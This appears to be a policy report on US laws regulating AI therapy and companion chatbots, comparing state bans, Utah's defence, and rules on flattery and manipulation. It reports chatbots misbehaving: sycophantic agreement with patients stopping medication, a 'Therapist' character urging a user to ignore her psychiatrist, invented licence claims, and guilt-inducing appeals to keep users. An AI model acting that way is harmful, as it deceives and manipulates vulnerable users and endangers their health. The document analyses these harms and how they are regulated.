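The FDA has not yet had to apply any of this to a generative AI therapist. By November 2025 it had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, none of them using AI, and Moen found no generative AI product for a mental health condition on the agency's list by September 2026. Outside mental health, sources disagree. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, while Innolitics treats UpDoc's insulin app as a cleared device containing a language model. They may be counting differently, because the app's language model does not calculate the dose.

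A therapy chatbot could also reach patients before authorisation. In December 2025 the FDA announced TEMPO, a pilot linked to a Medicare payment programme for chronic conditions. For selected digital devices, including some for behavioural health, the agency may choose not to enforce the authorisation requirement while the makers collect and share patient data. Suppose a chatbot entered the pilot. If its maker collected only depression scores and satisfaction ratings, good results could hide cases where the chatbot tells patients they are right to stop their medication. To find those cases, someone would have to read the conversations or test the chatbot with mistaken statements that patients might make.

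## What do state laws on AI therapy forbid?

Most state laws on AI therapy prohibit companies from either offering therapy without a licensed human or presenting a chatbot as a therapist. None forbids a warm tone, so a company can often comply by changing what it claims without changing the chatbot's manner. Nevada's law also covers what a company programs a chatbot to do. Utah permits therapy chatbots that disclose they are AI.

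### Laws against offering therapy

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect in August 2025. It bars people and companies from providing, advertising or otherwise offering therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. The Act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. The word "improve" could cover much wellness coaching, but the Act exempts public self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy".

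The Act regulates a chatbot's manner in only one provision. Licensed professionals may not let AI engage clients in "therapeutic communication", which includes "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress. They also may not let AI detect emotions. A counsellor in Chicago therefore can't have a chatbot comfort clients between sessions. But these rules apply only to licensed professionals, and the definition of therapeutic communication covers only clinical or professional settings. An app company can offer the public the same empathy if it is not offering therapy.

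Much of this wording reappears in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026). Its definition of therapy omits "improve", so the ban covers only diagnosis and treatment. The act also exempts AI tools that the FDA has cleared. One clause covers AI "designed to simulate emotional attachment, bonding, or dependency", and none of these therapy laws comes closer to regulating emotional conduct. But the clause only requires therapists to inform patients and get their written consent before using such AI where sessions are recorded or transcribed, and it places no such duty on companies that sell the same AI directly to the public.

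Vermont is the only state where empathy is part of the ban on companies. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) prohibits companies from offering mental health services unless a mental health professional provides them or they are part of an approved study. The Act defines these services as ones delivered through "therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions", and its examples of therapeutic communication include "reassurance or empathy in response to emotional or psychological distress". A sympathetic reply with a clinical purpose can therefore help make a service unlawful. If courts read "and" literally, the service must also involve therapeutic decisions, which are final clinical determinations about diagnosis or treatment.

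Maine's governor signed *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* in April 2026. According to the law firm Orrick, the act prohibits advertising or offering therapy through internet-based AI unless a licensed professional provides the therapy, with an exception for approved research. A violation may count as an unfair trade practice.

### Laws against claiming to be a therapist

The central rule of Tennessee's law, quoted by LexBlog (2026), forbids developers and deployers to advertise or represent that an AI system "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional". The law regulates what a system is claimed to be, but not how it converses with users. Idaho passed a similar law in the same week, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*. Nebraska followed in April 2026. Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing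 Chatbots and Mental Health* reports that a conversational AI service there must disclose that it is AI and may not represent itself as designed to provide professional mental health care.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) forbids an AI provider from stating or implying that its system is "a therapist, a clinical therapist, a counselor, a psychiatrist, a doctor" or anything else that people commonly call a mental health provider. The rule also applies to any "component, feature, avatar or embodiment" of the system, so it covers a character's name and probably a picture of someone in a white coat. The list omits "psychologist," but the catch-all plainly covers it.

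Nevada's rule may be harder to apply when a chatbot invents its own credentials, because it covers statements that the provider makes itself or "knowingly" causes or programs the system to make. The Consumer Federation of America's test character claimed to have a North Carolina licence even though its description stated that it had none. In a similar case in Nevada, the provider could argue that it had not knowingly caused the claim, at least until someone reported it.

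Nevada also forbids providers from offering a system "specifically programmed" to give a service that would count as professional mental health care if a human gave it. This rule applies whatever the provider claims about the system, so a chatbot programmed to deliver a course of treatment for depression would break it even if it were called a "coach."

Colorado's *House Bill 26-1195* mainly regulates professionals, who may not let AI communicate therapeutically with a client unless they take part in real time. A separate rule for everyone else prohibits using "any term, letter, or phrase in the advertising, interface, or outputs" of an AI system to imply that a licensed psychotherapist provides or endorses its replies, or that the replies are equivalent to a psychotherapist's services. The rule also prohibits claims to provide psychotherapy.

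Colorado's rule is better suited than Nevada's to claims that a chatbot improvises, because it covers outputs and omits Nevada's word "knowingly". It also bars companies from suggesting that a user's data has protection comparable to a therapist's duty of confidentiality. A friendly line such as "You can tell me anything, it's as private as a therapist's office" could break the law because of what it promises, not because it is friendly.

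California's AB 489 applies to health care generally. According to Yoo, Razmazma and colleagues, in *The New Regulatory Reality for AI in Healthcare*, it bars professional terms, interface elements and letters such as "M.D." that suggest care from a licensed human when no licensed person oversees the system. They advise companies to avoid names like "AI Doctor" and "Nursebot". Their compliance checklist, which is lawyers' advice rather than the wording of the statute, also lists tone, icons and terminology as things that might imply professional authority. A chatbot that sounds like a hospital consultant may therefore be riskier under AB 489 than one that sounds like a friend, although the experiments on accuracy raised more concern about the friendly tone.

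| State | Main rule | Penalty | Enforcer | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | No therapy for the public unless a licensed professional conducts it | Up to $10,000 per violation | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | August 2025 |
| Rhode Island | As in Illinois, but therapy means only diagnosis or treatment | No fine stated for the ban | Executive Office of Health and Human Services investigates | 22 June 2026 |
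| Vermont | Companies may offer mental health services only through a professional | Consumer Protection Act remedies | Attorney general and private plaintiffs | 17 June 2026 |
| Maine | No therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it | Unfair Trade Practices Act remedies | Licensing boards may also discipline professionals | 29 July 2026 |
| Nevada | No claim to be a provider, and no system programmed to give care | Up to $15,000 per violation | Division of Public and Behavioral Health | 1 July 2025 |
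| Tennessee | No claim to be a qualified mental health professional | Private lawsuits | Private plaintiffs | 1 July 2026 |
| Colorado | No claim to provide or match licensed psychotherapy | No sum stated in the act | Licensing boards for professionals, consumer protection law for companies | 12 August 2026 |
| California (AB 489) | No terms or design implying a licensed clinician | Each term is a separate offence | Licensing boards | Passed in 2025 |
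| Utah | Mental health chatbots allowed, with AI disclosure | Up to $2,500 per violation | Division of Consumer Protection | 7 May 2025 |

Sources conflict on the effective dates of two of these laws. Orrick lists 14 July for Maine, but the Maine Hospital Association's *Legislative Wrap Up* (2026) gives 29 July for all non-emergency laws from that session. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) gives January 2027 for Rhode Island's therapy law. According to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026), that law took effect on passage, and the state's separate companion law starts in January 2027. Rhode Island's penalties are also unclear, as Orrick's *Rhode Island* page lists none for the AI provisions but suggests that an injunction or the loss of a licence is likely to be possible. Neither would affect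 an app company much if it has no licence and can withdraw from the state.

### Why counts of "bans" differ

Pluribus News' *States crack down on AI therapy* counted three AI therapy laws in 2025 and called those of Illinois and Nevada bans. Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026) counted seven bans by November 2026, adding Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

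The seven states counted as banning AI therapy forbid different things. Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island and Vermont restrict the service itself. Tennessee's law and the part of Colorado's act that applies to companies forbid only the claim that a chatbot is a therapist. Neither rule stops a company from offering a chatbot that behaves like a therapist without claiming to be one, though older licensing laws might. If laws against such claims count as bans, California, Idaho and Nebraska also belong on the list, for a total of ten.

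Other tallies differ because they count different things. MultiState's map of April 2026 showed five states with enacted laws on therapy chatbots, including Utah, where such chatbots are legal. Lopopolo's *U.S. states are all over the map* (2026), published in the business publication Quartz, counted six states that had acted against chatbots providing something close to mental health care. These included New York, for its companion chatbot law, and Texas and Pennsylvania, which had passed no AI therapy law and relied on older statutes. Pending bills add to the confusion. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reported that Missouri's legislature had sent its governor a bill containing a ban on AI therapy chatbots, but Missouri is not on Ruder's list.

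A company that wants to know where it can operate needs to read the state statutes rather than rely on a count of them. In Nevada, a chatbot called "Counselor" that offers only breathing exercises may have to change its name. A chatbot that treats depression may have to stop operating there, even if it has no such title.

### Utah's legal defence for therapy chatbots

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), usually called HB 452, defines a mental health chatbot as one that holds conversations like the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist. It must also be a chatbot that the supplier represents, or "a reasonable person would believe," can provide therapy or help with mental health conditions. The reasonable-person test makes persona legally relevant, because a chatbot that acts like a therapist could lead a reasonable person to believe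 this regardless of its terms of service. The definition excludes apps that only play scripted meditations or only connect users with a human therapist.

A supplier must make the chatbot disclose that it is AI before first use, at the start of a conversation if the user has been away for seven days, and whenever a user asks. The law also restricts advertising within conversations and the sale of users' data. It does not limit how the chatbot expresses affection or sympathy.

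Utah's most demanding provisions are optional. They create an *affirmative defence*, meaning that a supplier can avoid liability by proving that it met certain conditions. Lopopolo describes it as a shield against claims of practising therapy without a licence. To use it, a supplier must do four things:

1. It writes and implements a policy that sets out the chatbot's purposes, abilities and limitations, and describes 15 procedures for running it safely.
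2. It keeps records of the underlying models, the training data, its privacy compliance and data practices, and its continuing work on accuracy, reliability, fairness and safety.
3. It files the policy with the Division of Consumer Protection and pays a fee.
4. If someone accuses it of a violation, it shows that it was following the whole policy at the time.

Under the procedures, licensed therapists must take part in developing and reviewing the chatbot. The supplier must test it before release and regularly afterwards to ensure that its output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human. The supplier must also identify foreseeable harms and "potentially harmful interactions", describe what it has done to prevent them, and give users a way to report them. It needs a plan for responding in real time when someone is in acute physical danger. It must also arrange regular, objective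 reviews of safety, accuracy and efficacy, and put users' mental health ahead of "engagement metrics or profit".

None of the 15 procedures mentions tone, warmth or sycophancy, but several could cover them. Output that tells a patient it is brave to stop taking antidepressants probably poses more risk than a competent therapist's answer would. A supplier could list such agreement as a potentially harmful interaction and test for it with distressed and mistaken users. The rule on engagement comes closest to covering emotional conduct. A company that trained its chatbot on users' thumbs-up ratings, as OpenAI did for the April 2025 update it later withdrew, might struggle to show that it had put safety first.

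The law leaves these choices to the supplier. It doesn't specify test questions, an acceptable error rate or a way to measure the risk of ordinary therapy, which varies between therapists. The division must accept filings but doesn't have to approve them. The fourth condition gives a cautious supplier a reason to promise little, because one that promises to test every new tone for accuracy can lose the defence by skipping one test. Aldhalimi (2026), in *Governing AI for Mental Health*, adds that the law doesn't define meaningful involvement by clinicians, so a developer can satisfy that requirement with very little clinical input. She also points out that a supplier who doesn't want the defence can ignore these safety measures.

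Even so, this is the only one of these laws with a detailed scheme for testing what a chatbot tells users. An official could extend the scheme to cover tone by adding just one sentence that requires suppliers to repeat their accuracy tests in each tone they offer.

### A warm wellness chatbot under each law

Suppose a company with no licensed staff sells a chatbot called Robin, which it advertises as "a kind voice for stressful days". Robin tells users that it is AI when they first open the app, when they return after a week's absence, and whenever they ask. When a user describes a bad day, it replies, "Oh, that sounds so painful. I'm right here with you", and suggests breathing exercises. It never calls itself a therapist, and its designers have not programmed it to diagnose or treat any disorder.

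Robin claims no profession, so it complies with the rules on claimed identity in Tennessee, Idaho and California. It also meets the two Nebraska requirements described above. It makes none of the claims that Colorado forbids, and it could also qualify for an exemption for wellness tools if it conspicuously disclosed that it is not a substitute for clinical care.

Nevada's list of titles is no obstacle either. The second Nevada rule is riskier because it counts the "prevention" of mental illness and emotional disorders as professional care. A court would probably distinguish a breathing exercise for stress from preventive care, but the company should be careful about claiming that Robin stops stress from turning into depression. Nevada's self-help exception protects advertisements and statements about self-help products, but it doesn't clearly protect the products themselves.

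Rhode Island's ban covers diagnosis and treatment, neither of which Robin offers. Maine's ban also applies only to offering therapy. Robin is probably lawful in Vermont too, because it expresses empathy but makes no therapeutic decisions.

Robin's legal position is least certain in Illinois. Its purpose is arguably to "improve" mental health, so the company would want to rely on the exception for self-help materials. The Illinois General Assembly did not specify whether a chatbot that replies to users counts as "materials". In their guidance, Yoo and colleagues say the Act may not cover a wellness product that makes no clinical claims, but that it likely prohibits AI that converses with users in an "emotional or therapeutic context". The first reading fits the statute better, because the ban on emotional support applies to licensed professionals and Robin's company employs none.

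Robin is also lawful in Utah, but its warmth could affect its legal status there. It would count as a mental health chatbot if its conversations came to resemble those with a therapist and a reasonable user would believe that it can help manage anxiety. The company already makes the required AI disclosures, so it would mainly have to check its advertising and data handling.

If a user told Robin that antidepressants are poison and Robin warmly agreed, the company would probably still comply with all eleven laws. The reply contains no claim to a licence, and one such reply would be poor evidence that the company offers therapy. But if the company renamed the chatbot "Robin, your counselor", it would break Nevada's law, even if all its medical advice were accurate.

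### Do the bans protect people or cut off help?

Aldhalimi's main criticism is that clinical rules don't cover what patients use on their own, so a patient whose therapist may not use a chatbot can go home and use an unregulated one. She lists Illinois among the states that regulate clinicians, but the Illinois Act's ban also applies to companies that offer therapy to the public. Her criticism still holds for general-purpose chatbots, because the companies that sell them don't offer therapy. KFF's poll suggests that this gap in the law affects many people.

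Aldhalimi also objects that the rules differ between states and between professions. A developer has to change a therapy chatbot that is legal in Utah before offering it in Nevada. In Illinois, the law's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so a psychologist can face penalties for using an AI tool that a psychiatrist may use with the same patient. She wants a federal minimum standard based on risk, with states free to add protections and keep licensing clinicians.

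The laws also differ in how they treat FDA-authorised products. The Illinois Act has no exception for them, so Aldhalimi argues that it treats a vetted device as no safer than an unvetted one. Rhode Island exempts cleared tools entirely, and Vermont allows them if a professional prescribes or recommends them. Colorado exempts FDA-authorised products only if they do "not diagnose or treat mental health disorders", so a product authorised to treat depression would seem not to qualify. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would add a limited research exemption to that state's rules.

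Others argue that the bans deprive people of care. Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* warns that the law could prematurely deny residents "a new form of safe and effective treatment". Aldhalimi reports that about 40% of adolescents who need mental health care receive none. She also cites a survey of 1,058 adolescents and young adults in which 13% had used generative AI for mental health advice, and 93% of those found it helpful. That is evidence of demand, but users may also find flattering, mistaken advice helpful. No generative AI therapist has FDA authorisation yet, so the "safe and effective" treatment that Nevadans might lose is still largely hypothetical.

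Sponsors reply that the laws protect the meaning of therapy and still allow useful tools. Kiowa County Press' *These tech regulation laws passed the Colorado Legislature this year* quotes Senator Kyle Mullica's assurance that anyone receiving therapy in Colorado does so "with a licensed professional". His co-sponsor, Representative Gretchen Rydin, told Digital Health Insights that the law is reasonable and doesn't hamper professionals who use AI for administration. In Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy*, Mario Treto, who heads the Illinois department that enforces the ban, argues that people deserve care from qualified professionals, not from programs whose responses "harm patients". Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes a statement that the Illinois law is also meant to protect the jobs of thousands of providers.

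These replies answer the complaint about paperwork and administration better than the one about general-purpose chatbots. According to Maine House Democrats' *Kuhn presents measure to clarify how AI can be used*, Representative Amy Kuhn's bill would ensure that chatbots such as ChatGPT can't replace live therapists. Although the bill can stop a clinic from replacing its staff with a chatbot, it can't stop a person from opening ChatGPT instead of booking an appointment, because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT as therapy.

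Access and safety may also conflict less than the two sides suggest. The bans fall on companies that openly offer treatment, which are the ones a regulator could most easily require to run trials and test for sycophancy. A company that avoids the word "therapy" can keep its users without changing how its chatbot talks to them. Utah's approach keeps openly therapeutic products available and gives their makers a reason to test them, but it would protect users better if testing were compulsory.

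California's AB 489 already restricted claims to a health care licence. In 2026, the state's legislature considered a stricter bill, Senator Steve Padilla's SB 903, which was meant to restrict the practice of therapy itself. According to *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026), Padilla wanted to let AI handle administrative work and support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy. The bill would also have banned advertising chatbots as therapy. It appears not to have become law, since California is missing from Ruder's list of November 2026.

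## How do companion chatbot laws limit emotional conduct?

California, New York, Oregon and Washington have passed laws that ban certain emotional conduct by companion chatbots, such as flattering users, simulating romance or making users feel guilty when they try to leave. Almost all of these bans protect only minors. The bans take effect on 1 January 2027 in New York, Oregon and Washington, and on 1 July 2027 in California.

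Companion chatbot laws matter for wellbeing apps because a company can't avoid them by dropping the word "therapist", as it can with many therapy laws. They depend mainly on whether the chatbot can keep up something like a relationship, so a stress coach that remembers a user's divorce and asks how they are coping may well be covered.

### Does a wellbeing app count as a companion?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers AI systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and some voice assistants, but not mental health products. Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that a chatbot can meet this definition without being designed for companionship, so some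 general-purpose chatbots are probably covered too. Robin, the invented wellness chatbot that offers "a kind voice for stressful days", would almost certainly qualify if it remembered earlier chats.

New York has a narrow definition of companion chatbots and a broad one. The narrow one is in its first companion law, in force since November 2025. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, a system must simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking emotional questions that the user didn't prompt, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot that remembered users but only answered their questions would fall outside this law, but it would probably be covered if it opened with "Are you still upset about the argument?"

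New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which contains the new bans, also covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". That includes both forms of Robin, and ChatGPT. A research or customer service tool is exempt only if it can't respond on other topics. The law has no exemption for health products, so it would apply even to a therapy chatbot that the FDA had authorised.

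Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires much the same three features as New York's first law. It exempts software that operates solely for purposes such as "assisting or supporting patient or resident care services in a facility". A hospital could rely on this exemption for a chatbot on its wards, but the seller of an app for home use probably could not. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), in the version that passed the state's House, uses a definition that is closer to California's and has no health exemption.

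### Disclosure, reminders and crisis protocols

All four states require companies to tell at least some users that they are talking to AI, and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. California and Oregon require the general AI notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human, so a product with a robot avatar might not need one. Washington always requires it. Oregon also requires a reminder at least every three hours for minors, while Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* describes Washington's law as requiring reminders every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.

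A crisis protocol mostly concerns what the chatbot says and where it refers the user. The company has to detect suicidal messages, give the user a crisis line and keep the chatbot from encouraging self-harm. Oregon also expects the company to follow clinical best practice in deciding what happens if the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the referral. A chatbot could meet all of these requirements in either a brisk or a tender tone.

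The House text in Washington contains one rule about manner that protects adults too. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human or producing "any output that refutes or conflicts with" the AI notice. The Character.AI character "Psychologist" carries a notice that it is not a real person, but its messages above the notice describe its expression softening with compassion. A Washington court could find that this description conflicts with the notice, although a company would reply that users recognise it as fiction.

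No published trial appears to have tested the reminders these laws require. The closest evidence is discouraging, since an AI label did not weaken the effect of flattery in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. Pincus, in *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, told Washington legislators that a notice every three hours can't counter a chatbot that constantly calls itself "I". Pincus gave no data for this opinion, but it is consistent with the experiment.

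A more obvious weakness is that the reminder appears only after three hours. People in the MIT and OpenAI experiment and in the UK trial typically chatted for ten minutes a day or less, so few of them would have seen one. Ellen Hengesbach wouldn't have seen one either in her two-hour chat with "Therapist". Notices at the start of each conversation would reach these users, but nobody has shown that such notices reduce attachment.

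California's second companion chatbot law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), replaces the first law's special rules for minors, including the three-hour reminder, with broader ones. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The old rules appear to end in January 2027 and the new ones to start in July, which would leave a six-month gap.

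### What the chatbot may not do

Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes that California's first law had no comparable rules on manipulative engagement. Adam's Law adds them. The table compares the four states' main bans, all of which apply to conversations with minors.

| | California | New York | Oregon | Washington (House text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | "Excessive praise or flattery" out of proportion to the context | "Flattery or sycophancy" | Rewards or affirmations meant to reinforce behaviour or maximise use | "Excessive praise" designed to foster attachment or prolong use |
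| Claims about itself | Sentient, conscious, human or capable of emotion | Human, alive or experiencing human emotions | Sentient or human | Human |
| When the user wants to leave | Discouraging breaks | "Emotional appeals" of any kind | Simulated distress, or attempts to arouse guilt | Simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment |
| Romance | Expressing or simulating romantic interest | Implying any personal relationship | Simulated romantic interest, or adult–minor romantic role play | Mimicking a romantic partnership |
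| Who can sue | Public prosecutors, harmed children and their parents | Attorney general | Anyone injured by a violation | Attorney general and private plaintiffs |
| Starts | July 2027 | January 2027 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

If a chatbot told a 15-year-old, "Please don't go yet, I get so lonely when you leave me," the company would risk breaking the law in all four states. No ban in the table applies if the chatbot says the same thing to a lonely 40-year-old man. The research gives little reason to limit the bans to minors, since the people who became attached in the UK trial and those influenced by flattery in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were adults.

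Some adults will also receive the protections written for minors. In New York, a company may offer the forbidden features only after using an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor, so an adult who skips the age check should get the restricted version. California lets a company either determine each user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. A company can also exclude minors, and Eichen and Leong explain that Adam's Law then requires little beyond the age checks and a published description of them. The bans may therefore affect who can use companion chatbots more than how the chatbots talk.

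Two of the bans directly concern medical advice. California's covers discouraging a child from taking health concerns to a professional or a suitable adult, and New York's covers encouraging a minor not to seek professional help. The "Therapist" chatbot encouraged Hengesbach to disregard her psychiatrist, which would have been hard to defend under either law if she had been 16.

New York's ban on sycophancy could reach further, because the law doesn't define the word. If sycophancy includes agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, a chatbot would break the law by telling a teenager she is right to think antidepressants are poison, even if it never mentioned her doctor. New York's would then be the only one of the four bans on praise that also concerns accuracy. A court could instead read "flattery or sycophancy" as two words for fawning, in which case the chatbot's answer would break the law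 only if it also complimented her.

### What this means for apps that try to help

The same bans could make ordinary therapeutic techniques unlawful with teenagers. New York forbids unprompted questions about the user's emotions and any use of what the user said about their health more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. During its trial, Therabot prompted users to write about how they felt. A New York app for 16-year-olds could not do that, and if a girl described a panic attack on Monday, the app could not ask her about it on Tuesday. It also could not call itself "your coach", because the law forbids implying a professional relationship.

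Oregon's rule on rewards creates a similar problem if a company's app counts as a companion. Behavioural therapy deliberately reinforces helpful behaviour, so an app may congratulate a user on five days of breathing exercises. The statute forbids a system of affirmations "with the purpose of reinforcing behavior", and doesn't distinguish between good and bad behaviour. A court would probably want to allow the congratulations, but it would have to interpret the statute more narrowly than it is written.

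California deals with health products more directly. A companion chatbot may not try to diagnose or treat a child unless it was designed to do so and is regulated by the FDA as a medical device and under the federal health privacy law. This exception doesn't lift the other bans, so a device for depressed teenagers would still have to avoid excessive praise and "encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support". A therapist would accept the second restriction in principle, because patients should come to need therapy less. But offering support is hard to distinguish from encouraging reliance, and Robin's "I'm right here with you" could count as either.

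These restrictions have a downside if they drive teenagers away from useful apps. But the closest evidence on whether empathy keeps people in treatment comes from the Japanese trial, which involved only adults.

### How would anyone prove that praise was excessive?

If a chatbot told a 14-year-old who had finished her homework, "You're the most remarkable person I've ever talked to," an investigator in Washington would need to show that the praise was excessive and that the company designed it to foster attachment or prolong use to prove a violation. The House text also describes the forbidden techniques as ones that cause the chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship. And because the company only has to take "reasonable measures", the investigator would have to show that its precautions were inadequate.

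The excess is probably the easiest part to prove. Investigators could open test accounts as 14-year-olds, describe the same ordinary events many times, and ask independent raters to compare the replies with those of teachers or school counsellors. Cheng and colleagues made a similar comparison with humans to measure how often chatbots endorse people's actions. This would give investigators a rate rather than a single damaging quotation, but no statute specifies how far a chatbot may exceed the human rate.

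Design is harder to prove from conversations, since a model can learn to flatter without anyone asking it to. Investigators would want the system prompt, the scoring rules the company used in training, and the results of any experiments on how long users stayed. An instruction to "make the user feel special so they come back" would prove design. More often they might find only a reward for replies that users liked, as in OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update. The company could then say that it wanted better answers and never intended attachment. Oregon's rule has the same weakness because it also depends on purpose.

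Under California's rule, praise that is out of proportion to the context breaks the standard even if the company didn't intend it, though the company's duty is to take reasonable measures to prevent it. New York's wording is the strictest. It forbids design features that produce flattery "at any point" in an interaction. Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation, and courts can also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. A company would presumably argue that a single flattering reply is an accident, not a design feature.

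The word "excessive" is also a problem because, as the UK trial suggests, a company could keep every compliment within reason and still produce the attachment that California and Washington want to prevent. New York's ban isn't limited to excess, but for that reason it may also prohibit harmless encouragement.

Rules on a product's features are much easier to enforce. Adam's Law requires companies to switch off push notifications, limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, and restrict the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, unless a parent changes these settings. An inspector could check most of these settings in an afternoon with a test account. But a chatbot can give a child bad advice in the first few minutes. For example, "Therapist" came to support Hengesbach's wish to stop her medication well within California's two-hour daily limit.

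A legislature could instead regulate measured outcomes, for example by limiting how often a chatbot agrees with false statements about medicines. None of the four states does this. Adam's Law comes closest, because from July 2027 it requires companies to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified companion. The assessment covers foreseeable physical harm and severe psychological harm. It must summarise the company's evaluations and cite the public benchmarks and research behind them. A company that ran no tests of its own must explain why. Independent auditors will check compliance.

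This assessment could make testing how tone affects accuracy part of state law. A modification is substantial if it "materially changes" the chatbot's functionality or performance. If training a chatbot to be warmer raises its error rate on medical questions, its performance has changed, and a child who follows a wrong answer could be physically harmed. A careful company would therefore repeat its medical tests after changing the tone. But the law doesn't explicitly require this or set a passing score, so another company could treat the new tone as cosmetic and test nothing.

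California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that year, would have kept companion chatbots from children if they were "foreseeably capable" of harmful behaviour such as encouraging self-harm. This test requires no proof of intent or injury. But with enough effort a user can get a language model to produce almost anything, so a strict court might have found every companion chatbot foreseeably capable of harmful behaviour.

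### Are the rules too vague?

Companies and their lawyers object that they can't tell what these laws require. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI* (2026) warns of "ambiguous and undefined terms" in a law that lets individuals sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual damages, whichever is higher. Nobody publicly testified against the Oregon bill. In California, a broadband industry group opposed a separate bill on crisis responses because of its definition of a companion, which was taken from existing law and which the group considered too broad. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the group recommended New York's definition instead. New York's new law would do little to resolve the group's objection, since it adds the broader category that covers nearly every chatbot.

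The complaint also comes from outside industry. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Her question is fair. If a teenager writes that she has told her mother about her eating disorder, "That took courage" is a reasonable reply, but a company can't tell from New York's text whether it counts as flattery.

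Drafters have responded mostly by softening the duties. The Washington State Legislature's bill, as introduced, required companies to "prohibit the use of manipulative engagement techniques", but the House changed this to a duty to take reasonable measures. The Oregon Legislative Assembly made a similar change to its rule on statements that make a chatbot seem human. These changes protect companies that try to comply and sometimes fail, but they don't define excessive praise.

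New York lets its attorney general write regulations. Worked examples in those regulations would help more than another definition, because they could place "That took courage" beside a reply that nobody would defend. California's drafters at least tied praise to its context, which lets a chatbot congratulate a child warmly on a real achievement. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that OpenAI supported Adam's Law, so at least one large company seems to find the wording acceptable. A later section covers whether any of these restrictions violates the companies' right to free speech.

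Vagueness is more expensive when individuals can sue. In Oregon, a company whose chatbot repeats one ambiguous phrase to thousands of teenagers could face thousands of claims for $1,000 each. Washington also lets individuals sue, but LexBlog reports that its law sets no fixed damages. A plaintiff there would therefore have to prove a loss, which may be difficult when the harm is a month of unhealthy attachment.

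### Bills in Congress

Federal proposals have focused on who may use companions and what chatbots may claim to be. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 to bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. A ban would avoid having to define flattery. For users of any age, the bill would require chatbots to give regular reminders that they are not human and bar them from claiming to be human or licensed professionals. It would not stop a companion from flattering adults or making them feel guilty for leaving. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) cites another federal bill, the CHATBOT Act, among efforts to stop chatbots from impersonating licensed professionals such as doctors and mental health providers.

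Neither bill appears to have become law by December 2026. In late October, Levy said Congress was doing little to regulate AI while state legislatures were considering many bills.

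## What have regulators and courts done about chatbots' manner?

By late October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records published on a wellness app's website. State officials have sued over chatbots that claim to be doctors, and families have sued over chatbots that flatter users or simulate love. Most of these cases are at an early stage or have ended in settlements, so the record consists mainly of allegations. A judge who refuses to dismiss a suit decides only that the claims could succeed if the allegations were true, and a settlement does not determine who was right.

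### What the FTC was used to policing

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. A chatbot's manner could meet either definition. A companion chatbot that claims to miss its user may be deceptive, and one that praises patients for stopping their medication may be unfair.

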